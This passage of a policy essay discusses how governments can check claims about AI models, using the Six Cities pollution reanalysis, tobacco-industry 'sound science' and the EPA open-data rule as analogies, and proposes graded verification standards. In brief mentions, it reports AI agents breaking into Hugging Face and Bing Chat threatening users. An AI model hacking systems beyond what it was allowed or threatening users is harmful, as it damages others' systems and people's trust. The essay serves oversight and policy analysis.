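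Even a perfectly measured loss would be a poor basis for a limit on its own, because it misses everything a model gains from reinforcement learning. Kaplan's best evidence sets OpenAI's published losses beside scores on Anthropic's version of the capabilities index:

| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
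| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model. Customers never see a model's loss, so a company could also make it look worse at almost no cost, for instance by changing how it ends the training run. Making a finished product score worse would reduce sales.

### The reanalysis of the Six Cities study

In the 1990s, American regulators faced a dispute over confidential medical records. The Harvard Six Cities study, published in 1993, had followed about 8,100 adults for 14 to 16 years. After adjustment for smoking and other differences, the death rate was 26% higher in the most polluted city, Steubenville, Ohio, than in the least polluted, Portage, Wisconsin. The Environmental Protection Agency relied on this study, and on a larger one that used American Cancer Society data, when it set limits on fine particles in 1997.

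Industry groups and members of Congress demanded the data. Harvard had promised the participants confidentiality, so it declined to publish their records and asked the Health Effects Institute to arrange an independent reanalysis. The institute gets its core funding in equal parts from the agency and the motor industry. It appointed an expert panel to oversee the work and chose a team led by Daniel Krewski of the University of Ottawa through an open competition.

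Krewski's team first compared samples of the data with the original questionnaires and death certificates, and found few errors. It did find a programming mistake that had cut some participants' follow-up short and lost about 1% of the observation time. Correcting it raised the estimated excess death rate in Steubenville from 26% to 28%.

The team then tried other statistical models and added factors that the original researchers had not considered. The link between pollution and deaths held under nearly all of these changes, but it was stronger among people with less education. In the larger study, which the team also reanalysed, sulphur dioxide was also associated with deaths, and adjusting for it weakened the link between fine particles and deaths. Simply rerunning the original analysis would have missed both results, and the second is directly relevant to deciding which pollutant to regulate.

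The institute's reanalysis, published in July 2000, largely settled whether the original numbers were sound. The way it was funded made the result hard for either side to dismiss. The team saw the underlying records, so it could catch mistakes made before the original analysis began. Harvard's researchers cooperated and published their comments alongside the report, but they could not veto it.

The check also wasn't finished until three years after the agency had set its limits. That delay was tolerable for a study of deaths in the 1970s and 1980s, whose records would not change, but an AI company can replace a model several times in three years. Unlike Harvard, an AI company also sells what is being studied, and secrecy protects its business as well as the public. A similar check on an AI model would need a frozen copy of the model, a deadline measured in weeks, and some funding from outside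 the company.

### Arrangements for checking closed AI models

The least demanding arrangement is for developers to report more about their tests. STREAM, a standard that McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues proposed in 2025 after consulting 23 experts, covers tests of AI models' chemical and biological skills. It calls for developers to explain which threat a test relates to, how they built and graded it, how they elicited the model's best performance, how people scored on the same questions, and how the result affected their decisions. Readers can then notice gaps, such as a lack of human scores for comparison, without seeing any hazardous questions. But they can't verify the results from the report alone, and a company could have invented them.

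Under SB 53, California combines disclosure by companies with checks by government. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on the law, supports this approach but says the state needs more capacity to evaluate models. The law's definitions also limit what the state can see. When OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July, the state said the incident did not meet the law's reporting threshold (Pho 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*).

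The EU's Code allows companies to release their test files securely to a regulator. This permits a fuller check, because officials can re-run the scoring on answers that the public never sees. But they can't tell from the files alone whether the company left out failed runs or tested a different version of the model. If the company published a digital fingerprint of the logs on the day the tests ended, officials could at least confirm that nobody changed the logs later.

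Outside evaluators can instead test the model themselves, and how much they learn depends on their access. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) separate access to the model, information about it and time to test it. They define three levels:

- AL1: the evaluator can only send prompts and read answers, with minimal information.
- AL2: the evaluator sees part of the model's inner workings and gets substantial information.
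- AL3: the evaluator has full access to the model's internals and comprehensive information.

The evaluator's level of access matters most when a model does badly on a dangerous task. An evaluator who can only send prompts may be unable to tell whether the model lacks the skill or has learned to refuse. The evaluator can find out if given a version that does not refuse, or permission to retrain the model.

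Evaluators can also review a company's reasoning instead of testing its model. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* examines part of a risk report that Anthropic published in February 2026. Anthropic gave METR a draft of an internal review and answered more than two dozen questions. METR tries to mark every conclusion that relies on non-public evidence. This practice is worth requiring because it shows readers which conclusions they have to take METR's word for. Anthropic's report also relied heavily on non-public evidence, including internal test suites and monitoring.

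Tests on hidden data keep the questions secret from the model's developer, so a high score cannot come from training on the answers. NIST has long tested face-recognition software by running companies' programs on photographs that the companies never see, and its AITE programme uses hidden data to test AI. But if a closed model runs on its developer's computers, the first test sends the questions to those computers, where the developer could keep them. To keep later scores reliable, NIST would have to run the model itself, get a binding promise that the developer will not keep the questions, or use each set of questions only once.

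Embedded evaluators would have the widest view. Anthropic says in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that it plans to host evaluators from several outside organisations and give them access comparable to that of its internal risk teams. They would verify safety practices, report incidents and track measures such as how the company divides its compute. OpenAI has made a similar commitment, according to 机器之心. Embedding is the only one of these arrangements designed to give outsiders a continuing view of unreleased models. For now, it depends on voluntary promises, and evaluators who rely on a company for workspace and access may hesitate to report findings that embarrass it.

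| Arrangement | What it verifies | What stays on trust | Who can limit its independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structured report (STREAM) | That the company has addressed each item | That its answers are true | The company, which writes the report |
| Secure release to a regulator | That the files produce the reported result | That the files are complete and concern the right model | The company, through what it hands over, and the government that funds the regulator |
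| Graded evaluator access | How the model behaves, as far as the access allows | That the company deploys the same model | The company, which sets the access, the time and often the terms of publication |
| Hidden-data test (AITE) | Performance on questions the developer has not seen | That the questions have not leaked and measure the right skill | The government that directs the testing body |
| Embedded evaluators | Internal records, incidents and unreleased models | That staff do not keep relevant records from them | The company, which can restrict publication or end a voluntary arrangement |

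Reviewers' career prospects also limit their independence. Since working on the Carnegie report, one of its writers has joined Anthropic and one of its advisers has joined OpenAI. This does not show that the report is biased, but few people can do this work, and the companies they check are also likely employers. Joint funding like the Health Effects Institute's would help reduce reviewers' financial dependence on these companies, but it would not stop the companies from offering them jobs.

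An official should choose the arrangement to fit the claim. Prompting the model or giving it hidden questions would be almost useless for checking Anthropic's statement about 10^26 FLOP, since neither reveals how many operations went into training. A public report could at least name each model, its compute and the counting rule. A regulator or an embedded evaluator could then check those entries with the same two methods that outsiders use, taking the parameters and tokens from the training records and the chips and hours from the data centre's logs. If the two results differed by more than the usual factor of two, that would be a reason to look for missing runs. The evaluator would also need the records of any larger model used to train the released one.

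## Deciding how much checking to require before acting

An audit of a company's training records could take months, and in the meantime a government has to decide whether to act on the model or wait. A rule based on a faulty estimate can be expensive and protect nobody. But waiting for full verification can leave people exposed to a real danger, and it rewards companies that are slow to hand over their data.

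### The dispute over evidence-based AI policy

During the debate over SB 1047, a California AI safety bill, 17 researchers published *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (Bommasani, Arora et al., 2024). The statement argues that "highly committal policy" should rest on evidence that meets "a high evidentiary standard". A legislature that misunderstands a risk may make companies pay for safeguards against the wrong danger and leave the real one unaddressed. The statement therefore recommends studying marginal risk, the danger AI adds beyond that of existing tools such as search engines. It also says there was "no solid evidence" behind the compute thresholds in the EU's AI Act and President Biden's executive order.

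For the meantime, Bommasani and colleagues favoured transparency requirements, reports of harm after release, and a blueprint that matches possible events to responses. People who disagree about whether AI will soon make large cyberattacks easier could still agree on what to do if it does.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 that month, and he also called for an evidence-based approach in his veto message. Transformer observed that many people calling for evidence-based policy were critics of the bill who doubted AI could cause a catastrophe.

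Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell replied in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) that setting the bar for evidence too high can stop the evidence from appearing. Companies hold much of it and choose what to release. When Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened users in 2023, the company fixed the problem but never published a report on the cause. Other harms are hard to measure in a laboratory or have no precedent. The space shuttle Challenger launched successfully nine times before it exploded on its tenth launch. Those nine successes did not show that the shuttle was safe, since a run that long would happen about one time in twenty even if 28% of launches failed.

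Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers can do with their systems, from process regulation, which governs how they do it. A lack of information can be a good reason to postpone a substantive rule, but it is a reason to adopt process rules quickly, because they produce the missing information. The paper lists 15 process measures, including model registration, outside risk assessments, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers. By its count, the EU had fully adopted nine of them by February 2025, and the United States had fully adopted one.

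The same distinction affects how much evidence a compute threshold needs. If exceeding the threshold only requires a company to register its model, a badly chosen threshold causes some needless paperwork, a burden that Casper and colleagues call "practically negligible". They agree that a rule against deploying certain models would need a careful cost-benefit analysis.

The two groups agree more than their papers' titles suggest, since both want more disclosure and both would require more evidence for a drastic rule than for a mild one. Bommasani's group has since recommended that governments require companies to disclose more and protect outside researchers who test models. Stanford HAI's *Top Scholars Call for Evidence-Based Approach to AI Policy* adds that policymakers should help experts reach a consensus. But the 2024 statement never defines "highly committal", so an opponent of almost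 any rule can use the phrase against it. Casper and colleagues also point out that five of the 17 authors had company ties that the statement did not disclose. It should have disclosed them, though they do not make the argument wrong.

Casper and colleagues are too quick to treat process rules as cheap. The EU's threshold triggers costly duties backed by fines, and imposing these requires better evidence that the threshold is in the right place than requiring a registration form does.

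### The tobacco industry's "sound science"

Casper and colleagues warn that industries have used calls for more evidence to delay regulation. The tobacco industry is the best-documented case because lawsuits forced companies to release millions of internal documents. UCSF's *Internal documents reveal tobacco industry strategy to undermine unwelcome research* (2001) describes how Philip Morris secretly campaigned in the 1990s to change the standard of proof for the dangers of second-hand smoke. The company's public relations firms helped set up a "sound science" coalition meant to look like a grassroots group of scientists and policymakers. In Europe, Philip Morris promoted a set of "Good Epidemiology Practices".

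According to Bero's *Tobacco industry manipulation of research*, one of these practices was to disregard any relative risk below 2. A relative risk compares how common a disease is among exposed and unexposed people, so 2 means the disease is twice as common among those exposed. A large European study published in 1998 put the relative risk of lung cancer at 1.16 for non-smokers married to smokers and 1.17 for non-smokers exposed to smoke at work. Under the proposed standard, officials would have ignored both results, no matter how many people the researchers had studied.

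A relative risk of 1.16 can mean many extra cases. If a disease affects 100 in every 10,000 unexposed people, it will affect 116 in every 10,000 exposed people, which is 16,000 extra cases among ten million exposed people. Small relative risks deserve extra checks because a hidden difference between the groups can easily produce them. The industry's standard would have required discarding the evidence instead of checking it.

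British American Tobacco similarly planned to use a legal requirement for "structured risk assessment", which its managers believed would "remove the possibility of introducing public smoking restrictions" based on claims about risk. A standard that sounds neutral can therefore be designed to always favor one side.

When the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) assessed second-hand smoke in the early 1990s, tobacco companies attacked its methods. Some of their criticism was valid, and the agency improved its report in response. Bero thinks the volume of comments probably also delayed the report. A government should answer good objections from companies with a stake in the result, but it can set a deadline for submitting them.

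Baba, Cook and colleagues (2005) found in *Legislating "sound science"* that Philip Morris later worked with other companies to draft language for laws on data access and data quality. The 1998 access law opened federally funded research to outsiders but left industry's own studies closed. The Information Quality Act came out of the same campaign, but it did not paralyse regulators as critics had feared it would. The US health department received only 81 complaints in 25 years, according to Sharfstein (2026) in *Learning to Love the Data Quality Act*.

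### The EPA's open-data rule

In April 2018 the EPA proposed to stop relying on important studies unless the public could obtain the underlying data. The final rule, *Strengthening Transparency in Pivotal Science Underlying Significant Regulatory Actions* (2021), was narrower. It covered data on how health or environmental effects vary with exposure, in studies central to a major regulation or an influential document. The agency would give "greater consideration" to a study if outside experts could reanalyse its data, whether through public or restricted access. Other studies would get less, unless the agency's head granted an exemption. S&P Global reported that the rule applied to old studies as well as new ones.

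The EPA had reason to think journals' own sharing policies were not enough. It cited one analysis that found data available for an average of only 35% of articles in journals with data-sharing policies, and another in which researchers obtained both data and code for 44% of 204 papers in *Science*. The agency's Science Advisory Board supported the principle of sharing data. In *DATA TO THE PEOPLE!*, Janke (2021) expected the rule to be short-lived but thought its goals could lead to better decisions.

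Critics objected to how the agency would use the principle. The two drafts drew nearly a million comments, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Montana's *Environmental Defense Fund et al v. U.S. Environmental Protection Agency et al* (2021). The heads of the National Academies called the first draft a threat to "the credibility of regulatory science". The Science Advisory Board supported sharing but found little explanation of why existing procedures were inadequate.

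Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program's *The Downfall of the “Secret Science” Rule* explains that much of the concern was about the Six Cities and American Cancer Society studies. An independent team had already reanalysed the confidential records of both, yet under the rule the EPA could have given them less weight than a study with public data that nobody had checked. The rule favoured studies that could be checked, but it matters more to a regulator whether someone competent has checked them.

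The EPA had described the rule as an internal procedure, which let it put the rule into effect the day it was published. On 27 January 2021, Judge Brian Morris disagreed, finding that the rule "makes a substantive determination as to how the agency should weigh scientific information". The court cancelled the rule on 1 February at the request of the new Biden administration. The case was about the agency's legal powers, so it did not settle whether favouring open data is good policy. An appeals court had said in 2002 that making agencies obtain and publish the data behind every study would be "impractical and unnecessary".

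The ruling also complicates the case for adopting process rules first, because a seemingly procedural requirement about how officials handle evidence can determine which pollution limits remain in place.

### The expected cost of waiting

An invented example shows when checking before acting is worthwhile. Suppose there is a 50% chance that some risk from AI is real. If it is real and unregulated, it will cause 50 units of harm. A rule would prevent all the harm but would waste 10 units if the risk is not real. The example ignores the rule's cost when the risk is real. A check costs 1 unit, always gives the right answer, and takes long enough for a fifth of the harm or the waste to build up.

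| Policy | Calculation | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| Never act | 0.5 × 50 | 25 |
| Adopt a permanent rule now | 0.5 × 10 | 5 |
| Check first, and act if the risk is real | 1 + 0.5 × (50 ÷ 5) | 6 |
| Adopt a provisional rule, check, and lift it if the risk is not real | 1 + 0.5 × (10 ÷ 5) | 2 |

Checking first costs slightly more than adopting a permanent rule without any check, because people suffer 10 units of harm during the wait if the risk is real. Under a provisional rule, the worst that can happen during the wait is 2 units of needless regulation. The best policy depends on the size of the harm:

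| Harm if the risk is real | Never act | Permanent rule | Check first | Provisional rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 5 | 1.2 | 2 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 5 | 1.5 | 2 |
| 10 | 5 | 5 | 2 | 2 |
| 50 | 25 | 5 | 6 | 2 |
| 500 | 250 | 5 | 51 | 2 |

Bommasani and colleagues' caution makes sense in the top two rows, where the harm is smaller than the burden of a needless rule, and Casper and colleagues' impatience makes sense in the bottom two.

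Let p be the probability that the risk is real, H the harm and R the cost of a needless rule. A provisional rule is better than checking first when pH is greater than (1 − p)R. An official would use the same test to choose between a permanent rule and no rule if no check were possible, so an official waiting for a check should do whatever would be best if none were coming. If H is 50 and R is 10, the official should regulate whenever p is greater than one in six.

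Nobody knows such probabilities well. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, whom Casper and colleagues quote, argue that estimating the probability of a risk from human-level AI is meaningless because there are no past data to calibrate it. But an official who leaves the risk in the example unregulated during the check is acting as if its probability were below one in six. If the official states that figure, others can at least dispute it.

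#### Imperfect checks and rules that stay

Suppose the check is right only 80% of the time, whether or not the risk is real. If officials lift the rule by mistake, people face the remaining 40 units of harm. If they keep it by mistake, it wastes the remaining 8. The provisional rule now has an expected cost of

2 + (0.5 × 0.2 × 40) + (0.5 × 0.2 × 8) = 6.8

This is worse than the permanent rule's 5. In this example, a check has to be right more than 87.5% of the time to be worth commissioning. Some real checks fall well short of that. For example, a repeat test with 200 new questions would miss a genuine ten-point drop in a model's score nearly half the time.

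False reassurance is five times as bad as a false alarm here, so officials should want stronger evidence to lift the rule than to keep it. If the rule were expensive and the harm it guards against were small, they should want stronger evidence to keep it.

Governments may also fail to lift a rule after a check shows that it is unnecessary. If the chance of this is 50%, the provisional rule costs 4 units, and at 75% it costs 5, the same as a permanent rule. If the harm were 20 instead of 50, checking first would cost 3, so a provisional rule would be better only if the chance of failing to lift it were below 25%. The Commission's slowness to revise the EU's compute threshold gives some reason for concern.

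The rule may also work less well than hoped. If it prevents only half of the 50 units of harm, the total loss is 14.5 units with the provisional rule, 16 with checking first and 17.5 with a permanent rule. The provisional rule still has the lowest loss, but its relative advantage is much smaller, and checking first is now better than a permanent rule.

### A graded standard

Three questions can help an official decide how much checking a number needs.

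1. Would another plausible value change the decision? If not, more precision is worth little. Suppose a rule would remove some catastrophic risk completely. If the probability of the catastrophe is 3%, a provisional rule is better than waiting when the harm is at least 32 times the cost of a needless rule. At 0.38%, the harm has to be about 262 times that cost. Officials who agree that the harm would be a thousand times larger do not need to settle which probability is right.
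2. How much would a mistake cost, in either direction? A check that costs more than the mistake it might prevent is a waste.
3. How quickly could the government undo the mistake? If it can do so quickly, it can act now and check afterwards.

The three grades below are a proposal based on these questions. No government uses them, and the time limits are matters of judgement.

| | Basic | Standard | Full |
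|---|---|---|---|
| When it applies | Every plausible value leads to the same decision, or a mistake would be cheap | The number could change the decision, but the government could undo a costly mistake within a year | The number could change the decision, and a costly mistake would be hard to undo |
| Checks | Trace the figure to its data and confirm that someone independent has seen them | Basic checks, plus re-running the calculation or test, reading the code and trying other reasonable analyses | Standard checks, plus new data from a separate team and a comparison of the measure with real-world performance |
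| Time allowed | Two working days | Four weeks | Four months |
| Who checks | An official outside the team that wants to use the figure | A government analyst or evaluator who did not produce it | An outside team chosen by a scientific panel |
| Who pays | The department | The regulator, while the company pays to prepare its own files | A levy on large developers, plus public money |
| What triggers a re-check | A new use for the figure | A correction, a new version of the data or model, or 12 months | The same events, a failed replication, a serious incident, or six months |

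A competent reviewer can check a complete replication package in hours, and AI agents can speed up the re-run, so most of the four weeks is for getting access and resolving mismatches. Some replications will take longer than four months. When the time runs out, officials should decide on the evidence they have, because otherwise a company could block a rule by being slow. If a company withholds the data behind its own figure, officials should not rely on it.

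If a government can easily lift a provisional rule, it can adopt the rule after a Standard check, or after a Basic one in an emergency. Making the rule permanent or lifting it would need a Full check if a mistake would be hard to undo.

The rule also needs a review date, by which the regulator must publish the results and confirm, change or lift it. Automatic expiry would stop officials from leaving the rule in place by default, but it would also encourage companies to withhold data until the rule lapsed. One compromise is to let the regulator renew the rule once, and to pause the countdown to expiry while a company refuses access.

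#### Who pays for the checks

Tobacco research shows the risk of letting companies pay checkers directly. Bero describes a study of 106 review articles on passive smoking. The odds that a review would conclude that passive smoking was harmless were about 88 times higher if its author had ties to the tobacco industry (95% interval 16 to 477). The quality of the reviews' methods did not explain the difference, so a regulator could not have relied on quality scores to catch the bias.

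That industry is extreme, so the figure should not be applied to AI companies. But a levy paid into a common fund, similar to the joint funding behind the Six Cities reanalysis, would still be safer than a contract between a developer and its evaluator. The panel that chooses the team should also be independent of the officials drafting the rule, who have an interest in the result too.

#### Reassuring estimates

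The grade of checking depends on the decision, so an estimate that a risk is small gets the same checks as an estimate that it is large. Philip Morris's standard failed on this point because it set requirements for evidence of harm but none for evidence of safety. A regulator would make the same mistake if it required replication of every alarming test result but accepted a company's own assurance that its model was harmless.

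Officials could still abuse the grades by claiming that every plausible value supports a rule they want, or by calling any mistake irreversible when they oppose a rule. Publishing the answers to the three questions before the check begins would make this harder. The EU AI Office's evaluation unit is also small, so it could organise only a few Full checks a year.

### Applying the grades

The EU's compute threshold of 10^25 FLOP needs a Standard check because moving it to 10^26 would change which companies have expensive duties, though the Commission could change it again. A Basic check would be enough if passing the threshold only meant filling in a registration form. For the Standard check, an analyst would re-run the growth estimate from a frozen list of models, try other rules for including models, and count how many models each possible threshold would cover. The analyst would also check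 whether any model below the threshold is as capable as those above it. Anthropic's disclosure about the compute behind its 2026 models should trigger a re-check. A company's statement that its model is below the threshold needs as much scrutiny as a regulator's estimate that it is above.

In the invented dangerous-capability test of flawed programs, the model scored 60%, but the interval around that score could extend below the 50% threshold for a security review, so the uncertainty could affect the decision. A Standard check is enough if the company will run the model on its own computers, because it can withdraw the model later. If the company plans to publish the weights, the result needs a Full check before release, because nobody can recall the copies.

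During the check, the regulator should treat the model as above the threshold. The 49% score on 200 new exercises would not be enough to show that the model is below it, since the interval around that score runs from about 42% to 56% even if the exercises are unrelated. The team would need more exercises to show that.

A score of 20% would get the same grade if the company wanted to use it to avoid a review, but the checker would look for weak elicitation rather than leaked answers.

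A government deciding whether to start hiring model evaluators might consult the Forecasting Research Institute's median expert forecast of 2050 for AI that outperforms top professionals. If the evaluators would be useful whether the milestone comes in 2030 or 2050, a Basic check of the forecast is enough.

Ministers might instead cite 2050 as a reason to postpone legislation for ten years. Their decision would depend heavily on the date, and a mistake could be harmful and hard to undo. The decision would need a Full check, which the forecast cannot pass because nobody can collect data from 2050. A forecast of 2028 would be just as weak a basis for a permanent ban. In both cases, legislators could use the kind of blueprint that Bommasani and colleagues proposed and write a law whose duties begin when a model passes a named test that a second team can repeat.
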